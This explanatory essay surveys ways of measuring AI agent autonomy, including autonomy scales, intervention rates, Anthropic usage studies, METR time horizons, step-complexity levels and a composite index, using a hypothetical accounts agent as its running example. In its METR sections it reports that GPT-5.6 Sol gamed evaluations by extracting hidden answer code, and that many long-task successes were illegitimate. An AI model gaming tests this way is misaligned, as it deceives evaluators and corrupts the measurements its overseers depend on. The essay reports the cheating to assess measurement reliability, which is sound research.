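Suppose the accounts agent does everything itself, except that the finance director has to approve each email to a supplier. This is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since the agent does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. It is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the director's only role is to approve.

The difference matters because there is no reliable way to convert one scale to the other. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agents, requires a rating of at least A.3 for inclusion, which it maps to level 2 on the user-role scale. By that conversion, the accounts agent would be at level 2, with the director as its collaborator, although the director never plans or does any of the work. A company that permitted agents only up to level 3 would accept the agent if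 it converted the A.3 rating, but reject it if it applied the user roles directly.

The scales disagree because they measure different things. A.3 depends mostly on how much of the work the system does alone, while the user-role levels depend on the user's role in the rest. Definitions of the top level also differ. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. The fixed script could not meet that definition, however long it ran unsupervised.

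A single product can also cover several levels. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, at levels 4 to 5. They rate HubSpot's Breeze at levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing a workflow, but at level 5 once an event such as a database change can start that workflow automatically. The researchers worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved, so their ratings describe how much independence the products allow, which may be more or less than the agents can handle.

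### Counting interventions

A company can get a finer measure than a level by counting how often people step in. Pittman describes a formula by Meakin (2021) that compares a supervisor's interactions with the changes a system makes to its environment:

independence = (changes made − interactions with the supervisor) ÷ changes made

If the accounts agent makes 1,200 changes while handling 100 payments, and the bookkeeper steps in 30 times, its independence is (1,200 − 30) ÷ 1,200, or 97.5%. If a software update then makes it save each entry in two stages, it makes 2,400 changes and its independence rises to 98.75%, though the bookkeeper does as much as before. Counting per payment avoids this problem, because the rate stays at 30 interventions per 100 payments. But both measures count a one-click approval the same as an afternoon spent repairing the ledger, so a company that wants to know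 what supervision costs should also record the minutes spent on each intervention.

Feng and colleagues propose a different procedure, which they call assisted evaluation. The tester sets a pass mark and first has the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. The level depends on how much help the agent needed to pass.

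Suppose the accounts agent handles 82% of difficult payments correctly by itself, 93% with approvals and 97% with advice as well.

| Pass mark | Least help that is enough | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 5 |
| 90% | Approvals | 4 |
| 95% | Advice | 3 |

The agent is the same in every row, so a level from this procedure means little unless it is reported with the pass mark and the tasks. The level also depends on both what the agent can do and how its developers designed it. An agent that has to wait for approval would stall in the first round, so it couldn't reach level 5 however capable it was. Testing a second version without the approval step would show whether the agent needed that step.

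### Scoring from code and from observed actions

Running an agent costs money and can do damage, so Cihon and colleagues tried scoring autonomy from the scaffold's code alone. They examined ten applications based on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers used settings in the code to score each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. One setting determines whether an agent requests human input at every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. The table's last column gives the raters' agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

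| Attribute | Scored as high autonomy if | Applications scored low / middle / high | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach both the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents can interact without a set limit | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | The agent never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
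| Observability | It keeps no logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Agreement was lowest on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The settings can also be misleading, since an agent set to ask for human input at every step may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They conclude that the answer might depend on which actions need approval.

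They also found that most developers had kept the framework's default settings. A score from code may therefore reflect the choices of AutoGen's designers more than those of the people who built the application. The method does not cover the goals an agent sets or pursues, which depend largely on the language model. Feng and colleagues add that code can't show how an agent and its user actually interact. If the accounts agent's code never required human input but the model chose to ask the bookkeeper about every third payment, an inspector would give it the highest score for human involvement.

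Pittman proposed a way to measure autonomy from the outside, for example when a military unit meets an unfamiliar drone and has no access to its code or mission. An observer records the system's actions and compares them with a table of how people perform the same actions. The comparison uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other. A score from 0 to 5.9 then translates into only a minimum driving level, because the system may be capable of more than it has shown.

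As written, the measure would probably give odd behaviour a higher score. A car that drove exactly as a person does would have an edit distance of 0 and be placed at the lowest level, while a car that needlessly changed lanes five times could reach level 5. The observer also can't tell whether somebody is steering the drone by remote control, which is the most important thing for a measure of independence to establish. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework, so these problems may be fixable, but remote control would be hard to detect from movements alone.

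### What usage data show

Developers can see more than outside observers because their systems record what people and agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with customers' agents that use its models through a public API. The study describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together.

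One measure is turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

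A longer turn isn't necessarily more autonomous. Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. Turn length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, harder tasks and improvements to the product also contributed.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Taken separately, approval and interruption rates would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether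 the agent became more independent as its users gained experience.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Of the stops that Anthropic classified, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

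Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents, each on a scale of 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings across groups of similar actions. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently.

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
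| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieval of patients' records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Routine checks and meeting reminders, which ordinary software has long done on a timer, score about as high as trading. The high scores seem to reflect the absence of a person more than any choice the system makes about what to do. Repairing a live application probably requires more choices than sending a reminder, but it scores nearly three points lower.

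Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions, but not precise. Claude made the ratings, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading most of the underlying data. Claude rated each action without seeing the rest of the session, and some actions may have been part of a test or had a later human review that Anthropic couldn't see. Claude also tended to detect human involvement where there was none, so the figure of 73% of actions involving a person in some way is probably too high. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the customers' agent activity was software engineering.

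Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is a comparison between how long a task Claude can do and how long it runs in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is based on human working time, so an agent could do a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn, and the difference doesn't by itself show that people give models too little autonomy. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models, the product and the staff's skill could all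 have changed in those months, so the data don't show that staff could safely have intervened less in August.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring who chooses the subgoals. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

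A subgoal can fall into either category, since "find out why the import fails" is a plan for the programmer and a detail for the finance director. The model could also only attribute decisions that were visible in the transcript. Still, the study separates two kinds of decision that a count of interventions combines. A user who steps in once to change the whole approach makes a more important choice than one who approves 50 file edits.

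Claude also did more work per instruction for more expert users, taking about five actions per prompt for novices and twelve for experts. Some of this gap came from differences in their work. After adjusting for task type and value, the user's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point expertise scale. This compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, which is much less than the raw difference but still substantial. An agent can therefore seem more independent because its user gives better instructions.

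Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved in AI research and development, although some parts of it are being automated.

### Permission and ability

When a finance director approves every email, the intervention rate is 100% whether or not the agent needs checking. To find out whether it does, the company could copy its systems, switch off the approval step in the copy and run the same cases through both versions. Suppose the company does this with 100 emails from each of two agents.

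| | Approvals required | Wrong emails sent with approval | Wrong emails sent without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent B | 100 | 2 | 19 |

The director catches only one of agent A's mistakes but 17 of agent B's, a difference the usual records would not show. Agent A could work with much less supervision if it were allowed to, while agent B needs the supervision it gets.

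The company can't always infer this from how often the director refuses an email. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve requests without reading them carefully. Five hundred approvals in a row could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the director missed some, so somebody else would need to check a sample of the emails.

Questions from the agent pose a different problem, because asking for help is sometimes right. Suppose one agent asks about 20 of 100 difficult payments and makes one error, while another asks about two and makes 12 errors. If each question costs the bookkeeper €2 of working time and each error costs €40 to correct, the first agent costs 20 × €2 + €40 = €80, and the second costs 2 × €2 + 12 × €40 = €484. The second agent is still more autonomous if autonomy is measured by the share of payments handled without a question, at 98% against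 80%.

However, the cautious agent doesn't deserve credit for every question. If it could have found 15 of the answers in the supplier's file, most of its questions wasted the bookkeeper's time. A fairer count would distinguish between questions the agent could have answered using its own records and questions only a person could answer, such as whether the company wants to dispute a bill. The agent should lose marks for avoidable questions and for errors that a necessary question would have prevented.

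### Subgoals and adaptation

Asking the bookkeeper can also be a subgoal. If nobody told the agent to ask, and it worked out that she would know why the supplier was paid €4,200, then it found a means to its goal, just as it would have by searching the mailbox. Asking therefore counts towards autonomy under the two-part definition, but it lowers the agent's score on most scales of independence. Anthropic describes Claude's questions in both ways, as limits on Claude's autonomy and as a form of agency.

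Independence is therefore neither necessary nor, as the fixed script shows, sufficient for choosing subgoals. Lassiter and Bent, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treat goal-directed behaviour as a separate dimension from autonomy, and they also treat learning and adaptation as its own dimension. To learn about subgoals, testers would do better to record who proposed each one, as Anthropic's later study does for decisions, than to count how often people stepped in.

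An intervention rate can fall because the agent is adapting, since an agent that learns from its mistakes should need fewer corrections. It can also fall because users learn when to trust the agent, a new model is introduced, or the work is easier for a while. In Claude Code, automatic approval rises from 20% to over 40% of sessions as users gain experience. Those users may have learned when to trust the agent, which could explain the increase even if the agent learned nothing.

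The erased-memory control can separate these causes if the supervisors don't know which copy of the agent they are checking. Otherwise they might correct the copy with a memory less often just because they expect it to have improved. Suppose corrections fall from 30 to 12 per 100 payments for the agent that keeps its notes, and from 30 to 24 for the copy that loses them. Learning then accounts for 12 of the 18 corrections avoided, and the other six are due to something else, such as easier payments. The company should leave routine approvals out of this count, because if a rule requires a signature on every email, the number of signatures stays the same however much the agent has learned.

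## Measuring how far a system gets alone: uncertainty, task length and complexity

A tester can leave the agent alone with harder and harder work and record where it starts to fail, instead of counting how often people step in. This requires a scale of difficulty, for which researchers have used the range of disturbances an agent can cope with, the time the work would take a person, and the number of steps it involves.

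### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

For the control engineer Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties. It has to achieve all the goals under all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. An airport train and a driverless car both carry passengers from one place to another, but hardly anyone crosses the train's rails, while the car has to deal with pedestrians, weather and other drivers. If there were no uncertainty, engineers could program every action in advance. He therefore defines

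level of autonomy = measure of the goals achieved × measure of the uncertainties handled

Suppose accounting agent A does all four parts of the monthly close (matching, posting, reconciling and issuing the figures) but can handle only missing invoices and duplicate payments. Agent B does only the matching and posting, but it can handle those two problems as well as bank files with moved columns, new date formats or new names. A tester could count the three file changes as separate uncertainties or as one, "the bank changed its file".

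| | Goals | Uncertainties, counted separately | Level | Uncertainties, with bank changes as one | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

Agent B is more autonomous by one count and less autonomous by the other. Antsaklis says the measures should reflect the importance and complexity of the goals, and the size and frequency of the uncertainties, as well as their number. He gives no general rule for weighing these factors against one another.

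He also suggests measuring uncertainty by entropy, which makes the grouping matter less. Suppose the bank's file has its usual format in 97% of months and each of three unusual formats in 1%. The entropy is 0.24 bits. Treating the three unusual formats as one lowers it only to 0.19, whereas a count of formats would fall from four to two. But with entropy, coping with rare events adds little to a system's score, even if one of those events would stop the company from issuing its accounts.

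Antsaklis's example shows how much the numbers depend on the measure. He scores the six levels of driving automation, giving each 10 points for its goals. He assumes that the intervention a system needs is inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can handle, so one can also divide the goals by the interventions. The table compares the results when he spaces the uncertainty scores evenly with those when he spaces the intervention scores evenly.

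| Driving level | Autonomy, from uncertainties | Autonomy, from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

A level 4 car's autonomy score is four-fifths of a level 5 car's in one column and a twentieth in the other. The order is the same in both, so a buyer can use the scores to rank these cars but not to judge how much their autonomy differs.

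The definition is deliberately independent of how a system achieves its goals. A script with a separate routine for each of five disturbances scores the same as an agent that works out what to do about each one. Antsaklis regards planning and learning as ways to raise the level of autonomy, because they let a system cope with more uncertainty, but the level doesn't show whether a system has either.

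### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Using this scale avoids the problem of counting goals. The paper comes from METR, which tests AI agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

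1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
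4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + *e*^(*sd*))

where *d* is the number of doublings by which the task is longer than the 50% horizon, and *s* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls with each doubling. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, we need *e*^(0.7*d*) = 0.25, which gives *d* = −1.98. The task must therefore be about two halvings shorter than two hours, or about 30 minutes.

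| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If the curve held for very short tasks, the agent's 99% horizon would be about 76 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56. For a company that needs four successes in five, the relevant figure is therefore the 80% horizon, which is less than a fifth as long as the headline 50% horizon.

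An agent with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the accounts agent had a similar record, a failed job would often fail again when rerun, so the company would do better to find out which jobs the agent can do.

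The horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, whereas turn duration in Claude Code measures how long an agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. Matching 600 payments at a minute each would take a bookkeeper ten hours, but it's still a one-minute task done 600 times, because the company could divide the payments among many agents. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

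### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

The table gives horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), followed by two later measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reports the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
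| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

METR published its most recent update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

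The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. In January 2026 its set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on just five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally, noting that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate would fall to 50%. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks.

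Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The problem affects other models too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes to be illegitimate.

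The choice of tasks affects the results too. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since an average of successful attempts leaves out people who might have needed much longer.

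Increasing task length by the same multiple can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Many models' 80% horizons have fallen in or near this flat range, where a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

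Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. The people whose completion times METR used had no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new employees or outside contractors. A bookkeeper who has closed the same company's accounts for ten years would be faster than either. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

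*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR figures from another capability index, so the ratios combine any error in that conversion with the difference between test tasks and real ones. Even so, ratios this large are a reason not to read a horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met the standard for an employee used by the research group Epoch AI.

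### Complexity levels and the jobs that benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to measuring tasks by human time because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who did it. They count steps instead. Their method takes the record of an agent's work, down to single clicks, and groups the actions into steps that each have a purpose. It then groups those steps into larger ones to form a tree. The complexity of a piece of work is the number of steps at the finest level of its part of the tree.

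| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open a section of an online dictionary to reach its picture quizzes |
| 5 | Log in to a phone system and find how a contact is related to the user |
| 7 | Inspect a data file and correct the field names in a script |
| 12 | Fill in a PDF form with calculated tax credits and check it |
| 14 | Implement a reinforcement learning algorithm |

To check the levels, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases. They acknowledge that the count leaves out how steps depend on one another and how much the environment changes, so it largely omits the uncertainty that Antsaklis's measure is based on.

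An agent's autonomy is then the highest level at which its success rate reaches a threshold:

autonomy = max{*k* : success rate at level *k* ≥ *H*}

Suppose the accounts agent has these results.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 91% | 86% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

With an 80% threshold, the system's autonomy is level 5, even though it misses the threshold at level 4. With an 85% threshold, its autonomy is level 3. Wang and colleagues ask for statistical confidence in the success rate, which would prevent some accidental passes, but a company would also want to know about the failure at level 4.

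The count can penalise good choices, just as a comparison with a reference plan can. It rates an agent that goes straight to the shared folder for the missing invoice as doing less complex work than one that takes six steps to get it from the supplier. Grouping clicks into steps removes differences in how agents carry out a plan, but not differences between plans.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to existing records from the benchmarks in their study. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents did best overall. Agents showed more autonomy in design tasks. They were better at self-contained reasoning and producing output than at finding information or coordinating with others, where they struggled even with simple tasks. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands scaffold did better than SWE-agent, and Claude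 models did better than GPT models, especially at medium complexity. The records predate today's leading models, which would probably reach higher levels.

Wang and colleagues devote the larger part of the study to which jobs the benchmarks represent. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them. They had GPT-5 match each task to O*NET, a US government database of occupations. One branch of O*NET runs from business and financial operations, through accountants, to tasks such as preparing adjusting journal entries. People checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

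Most of the benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields also involve mostly computer work but hardly appear in the benchmarks.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills, mostly getting information and working with computers. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think developers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. They recommend covering neglected fields, making tasks more realistic, and scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result.

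This uneven coverage limits the autonomy measure. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks are at level 6 or below. An agent can't show a higher level in a field that has no harder tasks, so a low level for legal work may reflect a shortage of hard tasks. METR also has too few long tasks, even in the field with the most benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using the levels to assign work. If an agent is unlikely to implement a whole reinforcement learning algorithm with 80% reliability, a language model or a person could divide the job and give the agent smaller parts. This is a sensible way to get the work done, but whoever divides the job takes over some of the choice of subgoals, so the agent becomes more reliable partly because it has less to decide.

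### A single index from ten axes

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to combine many abilities in one number. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. The scale has ten axes, each scored from 0 to 1: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of the system's model of the world, and economic output. The index is a weighted geometric mean:

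index = (product of each score raised to the power of its weight)^(1/sum of the weights)

A geometric mean penalises uneven abilities more than an ordinary average does. Chojecki wants this so that one outstanding ability can't make up for a serious weakness. Agents can still reach the same index in very different ways. For software agents, planning has a weight of 1.25 and self-revision 1.5, out of a total of 10.25 for all the axes. Two agents that score 0.8 on every other axis that counts could have the same index but different scores for planning and self-revision.

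| | Planning | Self-revision | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner that barely improves itself | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Poor planner that improves itself well | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Planning and self-revision are the axes closest to the two parts of the definition, and the index does not show which one an agent lacks. A company facing unfamiliar problems would want the agent that can plan, while a company facing the same problems every month might prefer the one that improves.

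The index hides even more when it is zero, because a zero on any axis that counts makes the whole index zero. Chojecki's lowest level, for fixed scripts, and the next, for agents that plan and use tools, both have a self-revision score of zero. The index therefore can't separate the fixed accounting script from the replanning agent.

The autonomy axis measures independence as the number of actions a system performs without interruption, divided by a set maximum and averaged over tasks. The formula doesn't account for whether the actions accomplished anything. If the maximum were 20, the agent that opened the shared folder and entered the invoice would score 2/20, or 0.1, while one that took 20 aimless actions in the mailbox would score 1. Fixed scripts must score at least 0.95 on this axis to qualify for the bottom level, whereas planning agents need only 0.5 for the next level.

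Some of the separate measures are better than the index. To score self-revision, the tester compares the system's improvement with that of a frozen copy, a method similar to the erased-memory control. In Chojecki's example, a system rises from 0.78 to 0.84 after changing itself while the frozen copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the tester credits the change with 0.04. At higher levels, a system must also improve by adopting a new type of tool, and lose that improvement when testers remove the tool.

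The higher levels also require minimum scores on individual axes, which reveals some weaknesses that the index hides. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it isn't yet clear how well the axes would work on real agents. Until that is known, a buyer would learn more from the ten scores than from their mean.

### What a long task reveals about subgoals and adaptation

A long task can be routine, and a short one can require both choosing subgoals and learning from experience.

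| Task | Time for a person | Subgoals the agent must choose | Earlier experience it must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-enter a year's payments in order, checking the running balance after each | 40 hours | Almost none | None |
| Find out why the imported total is €61,000 out | 30 minutes | Most of them | None |
| Get an invoice from a supplier who ignored two emails last month | 15 minutes | How else to reach the supplier | That the emails failed |

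Finishing the 40-hour task would show that the agent can work accurately for a long time, which is useful but involves little choice. Some of the most impressive long projects also have much of their structure set in advance. Cotra cites agents that wrote a C compiler or moved a large game to another programming language, work that would take people weeks or months. When a program has a detailed specification or a working version already exists, the agent can get its next subgoal from a missing feature or failed test.

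METR's long tasks provide some evidence about subgoals because they aren't lists of separate small jobs. An agent debugging a system, a job that would take a human 12 hours, has to decide repeatedly what to try next. But the horizon doesn't show whether those decisions came from the model, the scaffold or the task's instructions. It can also fall because of a subgoal the model chose itself. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden answers without anyone suggesting it, and METR counted the attempt as a failure because it broke the task's rules.

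Tasks with less obvious aims test this choice more directly. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that a system can complete very long tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing, although the designs could have failed for other reasons.

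A time horizon is even less informative about learning. Each attempt starts afresh, so an agent that forgets everything between tasks gets the same score as one that would have remembered. Trying another approach within a long task is replanning rather than learning. METR's procedure would also require telling a contractor with no knowledge of the company that the supplier had ignored two emails. Once the instructions include that fact, the task no longer tests whether the agent remembers it.

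Testers could use horizons to study both capacities by giving the agent a plan in some runs and erasing its memory in others. If a good list of intermediate steps raised the agent's horizon from two hours to eight, finding those steps was a large part of the difficulty. If its horizon on a series of related tasks was three hours with memory and two without, that would be evidence of learning, provided the confidence intervals were much narrower than those METR can give for today's best models.

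## From autonomy scores to workplace readiness

Workplace readiness means that an employer can assign an agent a defined job, at a stated level of supervision, and get acceptable results. A company choosing software for its accounts needs to know whether it can give an agent a particular job, rather than how autonomous the agent is in general.

Each part of this definition can change whether an agent counts as ready. The accounts agent may be ready to match payments to invoices if a bookkeeper examines the ones it can't match, but not to issue the month's figures without review. If the bookkeeper leaves and her replacement approves everything unread, the agent is no longer ready to match payments either, although its software is the same. The company also must define "acceptable", for example as figures by the fourth working day, no payment to the wrong supplier, and at most three entries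 that need correcting later.

### Using jobs as the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal at length. AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His sample of jobs includes financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor.

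Nilsson also based the test on whether machines could automate a job, not on whether any employer had done so. One reason, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), was that many present jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggested turning the idea into an operational definition by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It called this a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

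Counting whole jobs is a strict standard. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and a machine can do nine of them. It can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. Neither figure would help an employer much, because a person could do the tenth task, and whether that arrangement is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the handover causes. Nilsson's test leaves this out because it considers only complete automation.

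An exam also tests the candidate on a single day. Someone who passes a driving test will go on to learn the roads, but an examiner can't assume that an agent will keep learning. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a later proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, that lasts several days. A judge might train the machine as a call centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. An agent that couldn't use the training or the feedback would have trouble passing, unless it already knew the work.

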